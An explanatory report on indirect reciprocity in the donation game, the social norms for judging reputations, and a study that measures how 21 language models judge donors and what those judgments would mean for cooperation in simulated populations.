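# How language models judge reputation and cooperate in indirect reciprocity games

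## What is indirect reciprocity, and what makes a reputation good or bad?

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which people help those who have a good reputation, and earn a good reputation by helping. Those who help are later helped by a third party, often someone they have never met. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, credit the term to Richard Alexander, who saw moral systems as systems of indirect reciprocity. They turned the idea into a small mathematical game that later work builds on. In the game, one player decides whether to help another, and onlookers revise their opinion of the first player. Researchers now place large language models (the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude) in that game as onlookers or players.

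Much of the theory concerns how to judge someone who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation. Onlookers have to decide whether the refusal was mean or fair, and cooperation in the whole population can depend on their answer.

### The donation game

In the donation game, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse, which leaves both payoffs unchanged. If c = 1 and b = 5, a donor in a single encounter gets −1 for helping and 0 for refusing. The recipient has no move and so cannot reward or punish the donor. A donor who cares only about her own payoff therefore refuses.

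If everyone reasons this way, everyone gets nothing, whereas if everyone helps, a person who is a donor once and a recipient once comes out 4 ahead. The game is a social dilemma because each donor does better by refusing, but they are all worse off if they all refuse.

Repeated encounters are one way to sustain cooperation. Ana helps Ben today because he may help her tomorrow, and she can stop if he doesn't. This is direct reciprocity, and its best-known strategy is tit for tat, which copies whatever the partner did last time. Direct reciprocity requires the same two people to keep meeting, but indirect reciprocity, in which Carla helps Ana because Ana helped Ben, does not. Nowak and Sigmund point out that tit-for-tat players rely on their own experience of a partner, whereas players who go by reputation can use the experience of others. This is an advantage for anyone who deals with many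 people a few times each.

People behave this way in the laboratory. The 2016 review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski with eight groups of ten Swiss students, who played under pseudonyms. Each donor saw the recipient's earlier choices, then decided whether to give up 2 francs so that the recipient would receive 4. The experimenters told the students that direct reciprocity was ruled out. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) cites this experiment as evidence that people are more inclined to help those who have helped others.

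### What a good reputation is worth

Three strategies recur in the theory. Some players always help, some always defect (refuse to help), and discriminators help only recipients with a good reputation.

Suppose Ana lives among discriminators and is the donor to a partner with a good reputation. If she helps him, she loses 1 and onlookers give her a good reputation. If she refuses, she loses nothing and they give her a bad one. Let V be how much more a good reputation is worth to her than a bad one. In each later round she plays, she is equally likely to be recipient or donor. If she is the recipient, a good reputation gets her help worth b, and she keeps the reputation. If she is the donor, onlookers judge her afresh and her old reputation no longer matters. So V = ½(b + V), which gives V = b.

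A good reputation is therefore worth exactly one extra benefit, here 5, so Ana would save 1 and lose 5 by refusing. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) derives this value as a special case of a more general formula. The value holds when the population discriminates and neither the players' actions nor the onlookers' judgments depend on the donor's own earlier reputation.

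The calculation also assumes that the next donor knows Ana's record. Nowak and Sigmund relaxed that assumption by letting each player know the reputations of only a fraction q of the others. Discriminators can then hold out against defectors only if

q > c/b,

which with these numbers means knowing more than one reputation in five. The game must also go on long enough for a reputation to pay. The average number of rounds in a lifetime has to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 1.5 rounds if everybody knows everybody's record and 5 rounds if q is only 0.3.

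### Writing a norm as four numbers

So far onlookers have judged Ana only for how she treated a partner in good standing. In this literature, an observer is any third party who sees an action and assigns the donor a good or bad reputation, using a rule called a social norm. Theorists sort norms by how much information they need. A first-order norm uses only the action. A second-order norm also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the donor's own previous reputation.

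A second-order norm fits into four numbers. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, write them in a fixed order. Each is the probability that the observer judges the donor good after the donor has

1. helped a good recipient,
2. refused a good recipient,
3. helped a bad recipient,
4. refused a bad recipient.

A strict rule has only zeros and ones. Values in between describe an observer whose judgments vary. For example, if the last number is 0.6, refusing to help a bad recipient earns a good reputation 60% of the time. These values are useful for describing language models, whose judgments can change with the wording of a story.

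Four named norms come up constantly. All four begin 1, 0, because under each it is good to help a good recipient and bad to refuse one. They differ in whether it is good or bad to help or refuse a bad recipient.

Under image scoring, (1,0,1,0), helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the recipient is. It is a first-order norm, so its last two numbers repeat its first two. In Nowak and Sigmund's original version, a donor's running score rose by one with each act of help and fell by one with each refusal. The two-label version depends only on the donor's latest action.

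Under simple standing, (1,0,1,1), a donor earns a bad reputation only by refusing to help a good recipient. Either helping or refusing a bad recipient earns a good reputation.

Under stern judging, (1,0,0,1), a donor should help the good and refuse the bad, and doing the opposite in either case is bad. (Pires and colleagues misprint this norm as (1,0,0,0) in their Methods section, but their definition in words matches the code given here.)

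Shunning, (1,0,0,0), is the harshest norm. A donor gets a good reputation only by helping a good recipient, so a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whatever she does.

### Ana refuses Ben

This time Ben has a bad reputation, and everyone knows it. Ana, who has a good reputation, is the donor and refuses to help him. The table shows the reputation she gets under each norm, the reputation she would have got for helping, and how much better off she is for refusing. The last column again assumes that everyone else discriminates and nobody makes mistakes, so refusing itself leaves her 1 better off and a good reputation is worth 5.

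| Norm | Code | If Ana refuses Ben | If Ana helps Ben | Ana's gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | (1,0,1,0) | bad | good | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| Simple standing | (1,0,1,1) | good | good | 1 |
| Stern judging | (1,0,0,1) | good | bad | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Shunning | (1,0,0,0) | bad | bad | 1 |

The top row shows the problem with image scoring. If nobody refuses to help Ben, his bad reputation has no consequences and the incentive to help disappears. But refusing him damages Ana's reputation, because observers treat her refusal the same as a refusal by someone who never helps anyone. Roberts (2015) describes the same problem in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*. Withholding help from people with low scores harms one's own reputation, while giving to defectors erodes cooperation.

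Ana keeps her good reputation under simple standing and stern judging. Her refusal is a justified defection, which means that a donor refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation and keeps her own good one. Some papers call this justified punishment.

Besides hurting Ana, image scoring leaves discriminators vulnerable to unconditional helpers, who never refuse anyone and so lose their good reputation only by mistake. While everyone is in good standing, the two types behave identically and earn the same, so the number of helpers can drift upwards by chance. Once occasional mistakes produce a few people like Ben, the helpers earn more, because discriminators who refuse to help him lose their own good reputation and then receive less help.

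Unconditional helpers also give to defectors. Vallinder and Hughes call them second-order free riders because they contribute but leave it to others to withhold help from those who don't. If unconditional helpers displace too many discriminators, defectors can invade. Nowak and Sigmund calculated that this happens when the share of discriminators falls below c(2 − w)/(bwq), where w is the probability of another round. With b = 5, c = 1, full information (q = 1) and ten rounds on average (w = 0.9), the threshold is about 24 per cent of the population.

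In Nowak and Sigmund's computer simulations of a population of 100, with occasional random changes of strategy, discriminators displaced defectors. Unconditional helpers then drifted in among the discriminators, defectors returned to exploit the helpers, and the cycle began again. When they left out unconditional helpers, cooperation lasted much longer.

### Which norms are stable

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can outperform it once everyone else uses it. The discriminator strategy is stable if the reputational reward for helping exceeds the cost of helping when the recipient is good and is less than that cost when the recipient is bad. If the first condition fails, refusing everyone does better. If the second fails, helping everyone does better.

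Image scoring cannot meet both conditions, whatever the values of b and c, because it gives the same reward for helping Ben as for helping anyone else. That reward cannot be both larger and smaller than c.

There are 16 second-order norms whose codes contain only zeros and ones. The condition for good recipients requires the code to begin 1, 0, which leaves the four named norms. The condition for bad recipients then rules out image scoring, leaving simple standing, shunning and stern judging. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found the same three in *Global analyses of evolutionary dynamics and exhaustive search for social norms* (2007) by tracking the competition between unconditional helpers, defectors and discriminators under each of the 16 norms. Discrimination was stable only under these three norms. Under the other 13, including image scoring, defectors eventually invaded. Ohtsuki and Iwasa call stern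 judging "Kandori", after an economist who had proposed a related rule.

Stability does not guarantee that cooperation gets started. A population of defectors is also stable, because when nobody helps, a good reputation brings no benefit and a lone helper loses 1. Stability doesn't guarantee much cooperation either, and shunning is the clearest case. If everyone discriminates and observers occasionally record the wrong reputation, the equation given by Glynatsi and colleagues puts the long-run share of good players under shunning at one half, however rare the mistakes are. A donor who meets someone wrongly labelled bad becomes bad too, and so does the next donor who meets her. Under simple standing and stern judging, a donor who refuses to help a bad recipient is still judged good, so the same equation gives a share of 99 per cent when the error rate is 1 in 100.

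### The leading eight

In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa had already searched the larger space of third-order norms, which also take the donor's previous reputation into account. Such a norm assigns a new reputation in each of eight cases (two possible reputations for the donor, two for the recipient, two actions), so there are 256 possible norms. A strategy specifies an action for each of the four pairings of reputations, so there are 16 possible strategies. Ohtsuki and Iwasa checked all 4096 combinations of norm and strategy for evolutionary stability. The eight that stood out as able to keep cooperation high are known as the leading eight.

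The leading eight norms agree on five of the eight entries. In four of them, a donor who helps a good recipient earns a good reputation and one who refuses earns a bad reputation, whatever the donor's reputation was before. In the fifth, called justified defection, a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient stays good. The other three entries cover a good donor who helps a bad recipient and a bad donor who either helps or refuses a bad recipient. Each of these three can be either good or bad, which gives the eight norms.

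In *The leading eight*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) explain how the shared entries make a norm successful. The norm is nice, because good players keep cooperating with each other. It is retaliatory, because it detects and punishes defectors and justifies those who punish them. It is also apologetic and forgiving, because a player in bad standing can regain good standing by helping someone good. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found that the leading eight keep cooperation high even when donors sometimes fail to give the help they intended and observers sometimes misreport what they saw.

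Only two of the eight norms, simple standing and stern judging, are second-order. Image scoring and shunning both fail on the fifth entry, because under either norm Ana loses her good reputation when she refuses to help Ben.

Stern judging got its name from *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006), which simulated competition between norms in 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe had its own third-order norm, and its members played the donation game with one another and copied the more successful strategies. Tribes occasionally came into conflict, and the loser's norm shifted towards the winner's. The norms could take the donor's previous reputation into account, but the one that emerged ignored it. Pacheco and colleagues attributed its success to clarity: for every kind of recipient there is one good move and one bad one, a bad move brings immediate punishment, and a single good move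 restores a lost reputation. Stern judging's advantage over other norms is less certain than this suggests, because the simulation assumed that the whole tribe learns of every verdict.

According to Glynatsi and colleagues, people seem to broadly follow the principles behind the leading eight, but the evidence is mixed on whether people regard justified punishment as justified, which is the principle that matters most here.

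### Who knows what about whom

The search for the leading eight and the stability conditions above assume that reputations are public, meaning that everyone shares the same opinion of each person. If Ana thinks Ben is bad, so does Carla. A central rating system comes close to this, as does a community where gossip spreads quickly and accurately. When reputations are private, observers form their own opinions, which can differ because they saw different events or made different mistakes. Under any norm that takes the recipient's reputation into account, observers who disagree about Ben can then come to disagree about Ana when she helps him or refuses to.

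Even image scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation, supports less cooperation when a smaller share of players sees each interaction. Nowak and Sigmund ran a version of their simulation in which about ten randomly chosen players saw each interaction, and only they updated their opinion of the donor. Over time, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the total in populations of 20, 47 per cent in populations of 50, and 18 per cent in populations of 100. Ten observers are half of the smallest population but only a tenth of the largest, where a defector therefore more often meets donors who know nothing of his record.

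The theory so far covers encounters between two people. In a group, a player may face good and bad partners at the same time. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to that case.

### Judging and playing

A language model can be an observer or a player in the donation game. As an observer, it reads, for example, that Ana refused to donate to Ben and what Ben's reputation was, then labels Ana good or bad. Its answers over many such stories give the four numbers that describe its norm. In the study by Pires and colleagues, the models are always observers, and the players are simulated people who are assumed to adopt the model's judgments as their own.

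As a player, the model takes Ana's role. It receives some information about Ben's past conduct and decides whether to give, and how much. In Vallinder and Hughes's version, the model decides how many units of a resource to give up, and the recipient gets twice that number. No two agents play each other more than once, which rules out direct reciprocity.

The four numbers measure only how a model judges others as an observer. A model might call Ana good for refusing Ben but help him when it has to decide itself, or it might condemn her and then refuse him too, so each role needs its own experiments.

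## How do language models judge someone who helps or refuses to help?

Pires and colleagues made the main measurements of language models as observers, testing 21 models from nine companies in the first half of 2025. Nearly all the models judged donors the same way when the recipient had a good reputation. They disagreed when the recipient had a bad reputation, especially about a donor who refuses to help, as Ana refused Ben.

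### The stories

Pires and colleagues wrote five story templates with slots for names, the recipient's reputation, the recipient's request and the donor's action. One template, filled in with two names from the study, includes the sentence "From a past observation of Liam, you formed the opinion that Liam is bad." In this story, Liam needs money to eat and has asked Alice for it. The meal would benefit him more than the money would cost her, and Alice decides not to help. The model must then give its opinion of Alice, answering only "good" or "bad".

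The study used 16 names, two men's and two women's from each of four regions of the world, which makes 240 ordered pairs of donor and recipient. It used nine versions of the request. Eight range from a vague appeal for help to a request for food money, and four of those eight spell out the cost to the donor and the larger gain to the recipient. The ninth leaves the request out altogether. The recipient is good or bad, and the donor helps or refuses. Every combination together gives

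5 templates × 9 requests × 240 pairs × 4 cases = 43,200 prompts,

or 10,800 for each of the four numbers in a norm.

Since the set contains every combination, each story about a recipient with a bad reputation has a matching story that differs only in that reputation. Comparing a model's answers to the paired stories shows how much the recipient's reputation affects them.

The stories leave out the donor's previous reputation, so they cannot reveal a third-order norm. Of the leading eight, only simple standing and stern judging, which ignore the donor's past, can show up in the results. The stories also omit what Liam did to earn his bad reputation. They include only the claim that the model thought badly of him, and the templates differ on what was bad. One describes Liam as a bad person, while another describes what he did last time as bad. A human reader might well treat these differently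 when deciding whether Alice owed him a meal.

### From answers to four numbers

An answer scores 1 if its first paragraph contains "good" but not "bad", and 0 if it contains only "bad". "Neutral" scores 0.5. Pires and colleagues discarded all other answers, including those in which a model declined to judge. The norm consists of four numbers, which are the average scores in each of the four cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Phi-4 and Llama 2 13B produced many unusable replies, so their averages are based on fewer stories.

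Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini labelled the donor good in every story where she helped, whoever the recipient was, and in none where she refused to help a good recipient. When she refused to help a bad recipient, it labelled her good in 3 per cent of stories, or about 320 out of 10,800. Its norm is therefore (1.000, 0.000, 1.000, 0.030), which is almost exactly image scoring.

The table shows the norms of nine of the 21 models. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 gives the nearest named norm, though for some models this loses a lot of detail.

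| Model | Helped good | Refused good | Helped bad | Refused bad | Nearest named norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini (Microsoft) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.030 | image scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.956 | 0.135 | image scoring |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 1.000 | 0.145 | 0.996 | 0.621 | simple standing |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.000 | 0.197 | 0.997 | 0.685 | simple standing |
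| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 1.000 | 0.025 | 0.838 | 0.684 | simple standing |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.723 | 0.506 | simple standing, but only just |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 0.961 | 0.000 | 0.461 | 0.007 | shunning, with image scoring almost as close |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 1.000 | 0.022 | 0.265 | 0.826 | stern judging |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 1.000 | 0.849 | 1.000 | 0.835 | none; almost every donor is good |

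The 7B, 27B and 70B in the model names give the number of parameters in billions. Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model, and their number is a rough measure of its size.

### Good recipients

Nineteen of the 21 models labelled the donor good every time she helped someone good (a rate of 1.000). Gemma 2 27B did so in 96.1 per cent of these stories, and Llama 3.1 8B labelled her bad in 15 per cent of them.

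The models agree slightly less about donors who refuse to help a good recipient. Every norm in the leading eight judges such a donor bad. Fifteen models labelled the donor good in less than 6 per cent of these stories. DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 2 13B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 14 to 25 per cent, with GPT-4o at about 20 per cent.

Llama 2 7B is the only exception to the pattern, with 0.849. It is unclear whether this was the base or the chat version. Pires and colleagues list the base version among the models they used, but their results table names the chat version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. A base model is more likely to ignore an instruction to choose between two labels, so this result is weak evidence about the model's moral judgments.

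### Bad recipients

Fifteen of the 21 models labelled the donor good in more than 95 per cent of the stories where the donor helped a bad recipient. Their judgements are therefore not close to stern judging or shunning, because under both norms it is bad to help someone bad.

The models disagree much more about donors who refuse to help a bad recipient. The share of stories in which they labelled such a donor good runs from 0.007 for Gemma 2 27B to 0.835 for Llama 2 7B, and it is above one half for ten of the 21 models. This judgment distinguishes simple standing from image scoring, and stern judging from shunning. The models therefore agree on the judgments that all four norms share but disagree about justified defection, on which the theory requires a clear answer.

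Of the fifteen models that approve of helping a bad recipient, all except Llama 2 7B are spread between image scoring and simple standing, without clustering at either end. Phi-3.5 Mini, Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku are close to image scoring, with values up to 0.135. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the highest value of the fourteen, at 0.734. None of them is as close to pure simple standing as these three are to pure image scoring, so "simple standing" in the table means that a model excuses most refusals to help bad recipients, sometimes as few as six in ten.

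The raw range of the fourth number also exaggerates how much some models use reputation. Llama 2 7B has the highest fourth number, but it approves of refusing to help good people just as often as refusing to help bad people. A fairer measure is the fourth number minus the second, which shows how much more often a model judges a refusal as good when the recipient is bad than when the recipient is good. This difference is 0 under image scoring and shunning, and 1 under simple standing and stern judging.

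The difference is −0.014 for Llama 2 7B, so the recipient's reputation does not excuse a refusal to that model. It is 0.007 for Gemma 2 27B and 0.030 for Phi-3.5 Mini. GPT-4o's difference (0.488) is smaller than DeepSeek R1's (0.659), although their fourth numbers are nearly identical, because GPT-4o is more lenient about refusals in general. Llama 3.3 70B has the largest difference, 0.804.

Llama 3.3 70B is also the only model near stern judging. If Alice helps Liam, whom the prompt describes as bad, the model labels her bad about 73 per cent of the time. Gemma 2 27B labels her bad in just over half of such stories, but it almost never labels her good for refusing him. A donor who meets a bad recipient therefore risks a bad label whether she helps or refuses, which is the defining feature of shunning. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar norm, (0.847, 0.000, 0.614, 0.013), except that it approves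 of helping a bad recipient slightly more often than not.

### What a middle value means

In the theory, an observer whose last number is 0.6 judges as if flipping a weighted coin each time a donor refuses a bad recipient. The measurement doesn't support reading GPT-4o's 0.685 the same way.

Pires and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, and at zero the model picks the most likely word at each step. The same prompt should then produce the same answer each time, apart from small irregularities in the computing, so answers vary mainly because the stories differ in their names, request and template wording. A value of 0.685 therefore mostly means that GPT-4o answered "good" to about 68 per cent of the stories and "bad" to the rest, though "neutral" answers also pull the average towards the middle.

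A middle value therefore depends partly on the mix of stories. Models excuse refusals less often when the request is concrete and the prompt states its cost, so a set with more stories about food money would probably have produced lower values. Extreme values depend less on the mix. Phi-3.5 Mini gave the same answer in 97 per cent of the stories about refusing a bad recipient, so reweighting the requests could not change its average much.

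Pires and colleagues estimated how much each norm shifts by recomputing it for subsets of the stories, grouped by the gender and region of the names and by the kind of request. They did not group the stories by template, so their estimates leave out any effect of calling Liam a bad person instead of calling his last action bad.

Averaging also hides which rules a model combines. Pires and colleagues describe Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro as having no consistent rule for bad recipients, because their last two numbers are both in the middle. Grok 2's are 0.723 and 0.506. A model would get exactly those numbers if it followed simple standing in about half of the stories, shunning in a little over a quarter and image scoring in the rest. It would also get them with image scoring in about half, stern judging in a little over a quarter and simple standing in the rest. The second mixture treats helping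 a bad person as worse than refusing them in more than a quarter of stories, while the first never does.

Telling them apart would require comparing the twins that differ only in the donor's action and counting how often each pair of answers occurs. Grok 2 might even follow a consistent rule that takes the kind of request into account, which a norm of four numbers cannot represent.

### Do newer and larger models use reputation more?

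Pires and colleagues report that most families of models move from image scoring towards simple standing as versions advance and sizes grow. They see this as a shift to a more complex norm that takes more context into account. The claim can be checked within nine of the ten families in the study, since only Grok has a single model. The table covers eight of these families, and the text covers Llama, which has four models. Each cell gives the value for the first model and then the second.

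| Family | Models compared | Refused good | Helped bad | Refused bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | 0.032 → 0.197 | 1.000 → 0.997 | 0.311 → 0.685 |
| Claude | 3.5 Haiku, 3.7 Sonnet | 0.004 → 0.145 | 0.956 → 0.996 | 0.135 → 0.621 |
| Phi | 3.5 Mini, Phi-4 | 0.000 → 0.029 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.030 → 0.529 |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | 0.142 → 0.025 | 1.000 → 0.838 | 0.300 → 0.684 |
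| Mistral | Small, Large | 0.004 → 0.015 | 0.983 → 0.989 | 0.107 → 0.358 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B, 14B | 0.010 → 0.059 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.206 → 0.302 |
| Gemini | 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash | 0.025 → 0.250 | 0.620 → 0.970 | 0.699 → 0.734 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B, 27B | 0.033 → 0.000 | 0.993 → 0.461 | 0.497 → 0.007 |

On the two numbers for bad recipients, seven of the nine families end up closer to simple standing, all except Gemma and Llama. If each family were equally likely to move closer or further away, at least seven of the nine would move closer about 9 per cent of the time, so the pattern is suggestive but could be luck.

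The seven cases also vary in how well they support the claim. Phi fits it best. The later and larger model excuses refusals far more often when the recipient is bad, and hardly more often when the recipient is good. Claude shows a similar change, with some extra leniency towards everyone. In the GPT family, approval of refusing a bad recipient rose by 0.374, but approval of refusing a good one also rose by 0.165, so much of the change is general leniency. Qwen's approval of refusing bad recipients rose only slightly, and its approval of refusing good ones rose by half as much.

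Gemini fits this pattern least well. Gemini 1.5 Pro was not near image scoring to begin with, and its successor is closer to simple standing mainly because it approves of helping bad recipients more often. A recipient's bad reputation excuses refusal less in the newer model, where the fourth number minus the second is 0.484, compared with 0.674 in Gemini 1.5 Pro. The results for GPT, Claude, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral clearly support the claim that newer and larger models make more use of reputation, while Qwen's barely support it and Gemini's count against it.

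Version and size are hard to separate because the pairs of models differ in different ways. Phi-4 is both newer and larger than Phi-3.5 Mini (14.7 billion parameters against 3.8 billion). The Qwen models belong to the same generation and differ in size. Mistral Large is larger than Mistral Small, but the version tested dates from November 2024, two months before the tested version of Mistral Small. The Mistral pair is therefore evidence about size, and slight evidence against the idea that later means more complex. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their models' sizes.

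DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the same size, but DeepSeek used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make R1 reason before it answers. R1 judges refusals to help good recipients more harshly than V3 does, and refusals to help bad ones more leniently, as one would expect if reasoning made a model give more weight to the recipient's reputation. However, one pair of models can't establish that.

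The Llama family shows no trend toward simple standing. Llama 2 7B approves of almost everything. Llama 2 13B, with (1.000, 0.158, 0.999, 0.529), is about halfway between image scoring and simple standing. Llama 3.1 8B mixes image scoring and shunning, and Llama 3.3 70B is near stern judging.

Within each generation, the larger Llama model relies much more on the recipient's reputation to excuse a refusal. The fourth number minus the second rises from −0.014 to 0.371 in Llama 2, and from 0.013 to 0.804 in Llama 3. The Llama results are therefore consistent with the idea that larger models use reputation more, even though the largest Llama model follows a different norm. The Gemma results contradict this idea, since the 27-billion-parameter model almost never excused refusals that the 9-billion-parameter model excused half the time.

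Comparisons across families give little evidence that a model's size determines its norm. DeepSeek V3 has 685 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 14B has 14 billion, yet they approve of refusing a bad recipient about equally often (0.300 and 0.302). Phi-4 and Llama 2 13B are similar in size and both have a value of 0.529, while the larger Mistral Small has a value of 0.107. How a company trains its models probably matters more than their size, and even one company's models can differ greatly, as Google's and Meta's do. Pires and colleagues point out that developers don't design these norms, which emerge as a by-product of training. If so, there is little reason to expect the next version of a model to keep the same norm.

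### How current the measurements are

Newer models have superseded all 21 models in the study. The most recent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025, and the Llama 2 models date from 2023. Pires and colleagues posted their paper on 30 June 2025. In April 2026, Wei and colleagues still cited it as a preprint and described it as one of only a few studies of language models and indirect reciprocity between two parties. There is no sign of a revised version with newer models or of an independent replication.

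No one seems to have published a four-number norm for a model released in 2026. Santos, one of the paper's four authors, gave a seminar on the subject in July 2026. The seminar notice in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* (2026) again describes high variance within and between models but gives no new measurements. Other recent work tests models as donors. *SODE* (2026), a framework for studying social behaviour in agents built on language models, pairs an agent with a stranger whose public reputation score is high, medium or low. It measures how often the agent cooperates, but not how the agent would judge someone else for doing the same.

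It is therefore unknown whether the drift towards simple standing continued. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both newer than any model in the 2025 study, about groups of three. The models' judgments were close to image scoring, but the prompts were too different for a direct comparison. Part of the original study would be easy to repeat, because anyone can download and run 13 of the 21 models, and Pires and colleagues list the versions they used. Running the same 43,200 prompts on current models would show whether the trend has held.

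## What would happen to cooperation if people adopted these judgments?

Pires and colleagues used each language model's four numbers as the social norm of an imaginary population, then calculated how often its members would help one another. The results depend heavily on how the norm judges a donor who refuses to help someone with a bad reputation. They also depend on whether everyone has the same opinion of each person. The norm that produces the most cooperation when opinions are shared is among the worst when people can disagree about someone's reputation.

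### How the population model works

The population has 100 members, each of whom always helps, always defects or discriminates. The calculation covers all 5,151 possible mixtures of these three strategies.

Members meet in random pairs and play the donation game. A donor who means to help fails to do so 1 per cent of the time. Everyone else watches and gives the donor a new reputation, using the language model's four numbers as probabilities. Observers also record the opposite of what they intended 1 per cent of the time. An observer who would call the donor good with probability d therefore records "good" with probability 0.98d + 0.01.

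Pires and colleagues assume that reputations change much faster than strategies. For each mixture of strategies, they let reputations settle and then calculate each strategy's payoff, which is b times the chance of receiving help minus c times the chance of giving it.

Only then can members change strategy. A member compares her payoff with someone else's and copies that person's strategy with probability

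1 / (1 + e^(−β × (their payoff − her payoff))),

where β, set to 1, controls how strongly payoffs matter. If the two earn the same, she copies half the time, and if the other person earns 1 more, she copies 73 per cent of the time. A small mutation rate (0.01) also makes members switch to a random strategy now and then, so no strategy disappears for good.

These rules determine what share of its time the population spends in each of the 5,151 mixtures in the long run. The cooperation index is the average donation rate across these mixtures, weighted by that share. An index of 0.75 means that, in the long run, three in four encounters result in a donation.

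### A population of discriminators

Suppose that everyone discriminates, reputations are public, b = 5 and c = 1, and the norm comes from Llama 3.3 70B, the only model near stern judging. The payoffs below were calculated for this report by putting the paper's published norms into its equations, and do not appear in the paper.

Let P(G,C) be the chance that a donor who means to help a good recipient ends up with a good reputation, allowing for mistakes. Let P(B,D) be the same chance for a donor who refuses a bad recipient. Under Llama's norm these are 0.980 and 0.819. If a share r of the population is good, a discriminator means to help with probability r and refuses with probability 1 − r. Once reputations have settled,

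r = r × P(G,C) + (1 − r) × P(B,D),

and solving for r gives

r = P(B,D) / (1 − P(G,C) + P(B,D)) = 0.977.

A discriminator therefore receives help in 0.99 × 0.977, or 96.7 per cent, of her turns as a recipient. She helps equally often as a donor, so she earns (5 − 1) × 0.967 = 3.87.

Now suppose Carla is the only one in this population who helps everyone. She behaves like her neighbours towards good recipients but also helps the 2.3 per cent who are bad. Under Llama's norm, helping a bad recipient usually gives her a bad reputation, and the chance that she has a good one afterwards, P(B,C), is only 0.275. Her overall chance of being in good standing falls to 0.964, and she earns 5 × 0.99 × 0.964 − 0.99 = 3.78. She loses money and damages her reputation by helping everyone, so her neighbours have a reason not to copy her.

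Under GPT-4o's norm the order changes, and Carla earns slightly more than discriminators (3.87 versus 3.86). GPT-4o almost always approves of helping a bad recipient, but it disapproves of about three in ten refusals to help one. Carla avoids that risk by helping bad recipients, and the help she later receives as a result slightly outweighs what she gives up.

The same comparison works for any norm. Helping a bad recipient costs c and raises the chance of a good reputation by P(B,C) − P(B,D), and in a population of discriminators a good reputation is worth b. A rare helper therefore earns more than the discriminators whenever

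P(B,C) − P(B,D) > c/b.

With b = 5 and these error rates, a rare helper does better than discriminators when the third number of the norm exceeds the fourth by more than 0.206. The difference is −0.561 for Llama 3.3 70B, −0.079 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.154 for DeepSeek R1, so discriminators still do better under all three. Grok 2 is just above the threshold, at 0.217. Llama 2 7B is below it, at 0.165, but under its norm discriminators do worse than defectors. It so often approves of refusing to help good recipients that helping them is no longer worth the cost, and Pires and colleagues found that its norm produces no cooperation. Under the other 16 norms, a rare helper does better than discriminators.

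### Why simple standing does worse than stern judging

The table gives the same calculation for the four pure norms. The last column is the cooperation index that Pires and colleagues report. It covers all mixtures of strategies, not only a population of discriminators.

| Norm | Share in good standing | Discriminator earns | Rare helper earns | Rare defector earns | Cooperation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
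| Stern judging | 0.98 | 3.88 | 3.77 | 0.14 | about 0.96 |
| Simple standing | 0.98 | 3.88 | 3.86 | 0.14 | about 0.75 |
| Image scoring | 0.34 | 1.33 | 3.86 | 0.05 | about 0.51 |
| Shunning | 0.34 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.05 | about 0.24 |

Stern judging and simple standing look almost identical while everyone discriminates, but they give a rare helper different payoffs. Under simple standing, she earns only 0.02 less than the discriminators, which is the money she spends on the few bad recipients she meets. A discriminator who compares payoffs with her copies her 49.5 per cent of the time, so the number of helpers can drift upwards by chance.

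When discriminators fall below about 21 per cent of a population whose other members are all helpers, a defector earns more than a helper and defection spreads. Under stern judging, helpers rarely replace enough discriminators for this to happen. A discriminator copies a rare helper 47.2 per cent of the time, and this falls to about 46 per cent when four in five members are helpers, because helpers keep losing their good standing by helping people judged bad. The disadvantage in each comparison is small, but helpers would have to overcome it dozens of times in a row.

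Image scoring gives helpers a large advantage from the start, because only a third of discriminators are in good standing. Helpers multiply until discriminators fall to about 21 per cent of the population, the share at which defectors can enter. Under GPT-4o's norm, helpers stop gaining when discriminators still make up about 66 per cent, and only chance can reduce their share further.

Shunning has the opposite problem. Discriminators outperform both alternatives, but most of them have bad reputations and so receive no help. (With observers' mistakes alone, half would be in good standing. Donors' failures to help bring the share down to a third.)

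### Are newer models' norms better for cooperation?

Most of the measured norms lie between image scoring and simple standing, where the index ranges from about 0.5 to 0.75. Most model families are moving towards simple standing, so Pires and colleagues conclude that these families' norms are getting better at supporting cooperation when reputations are public.

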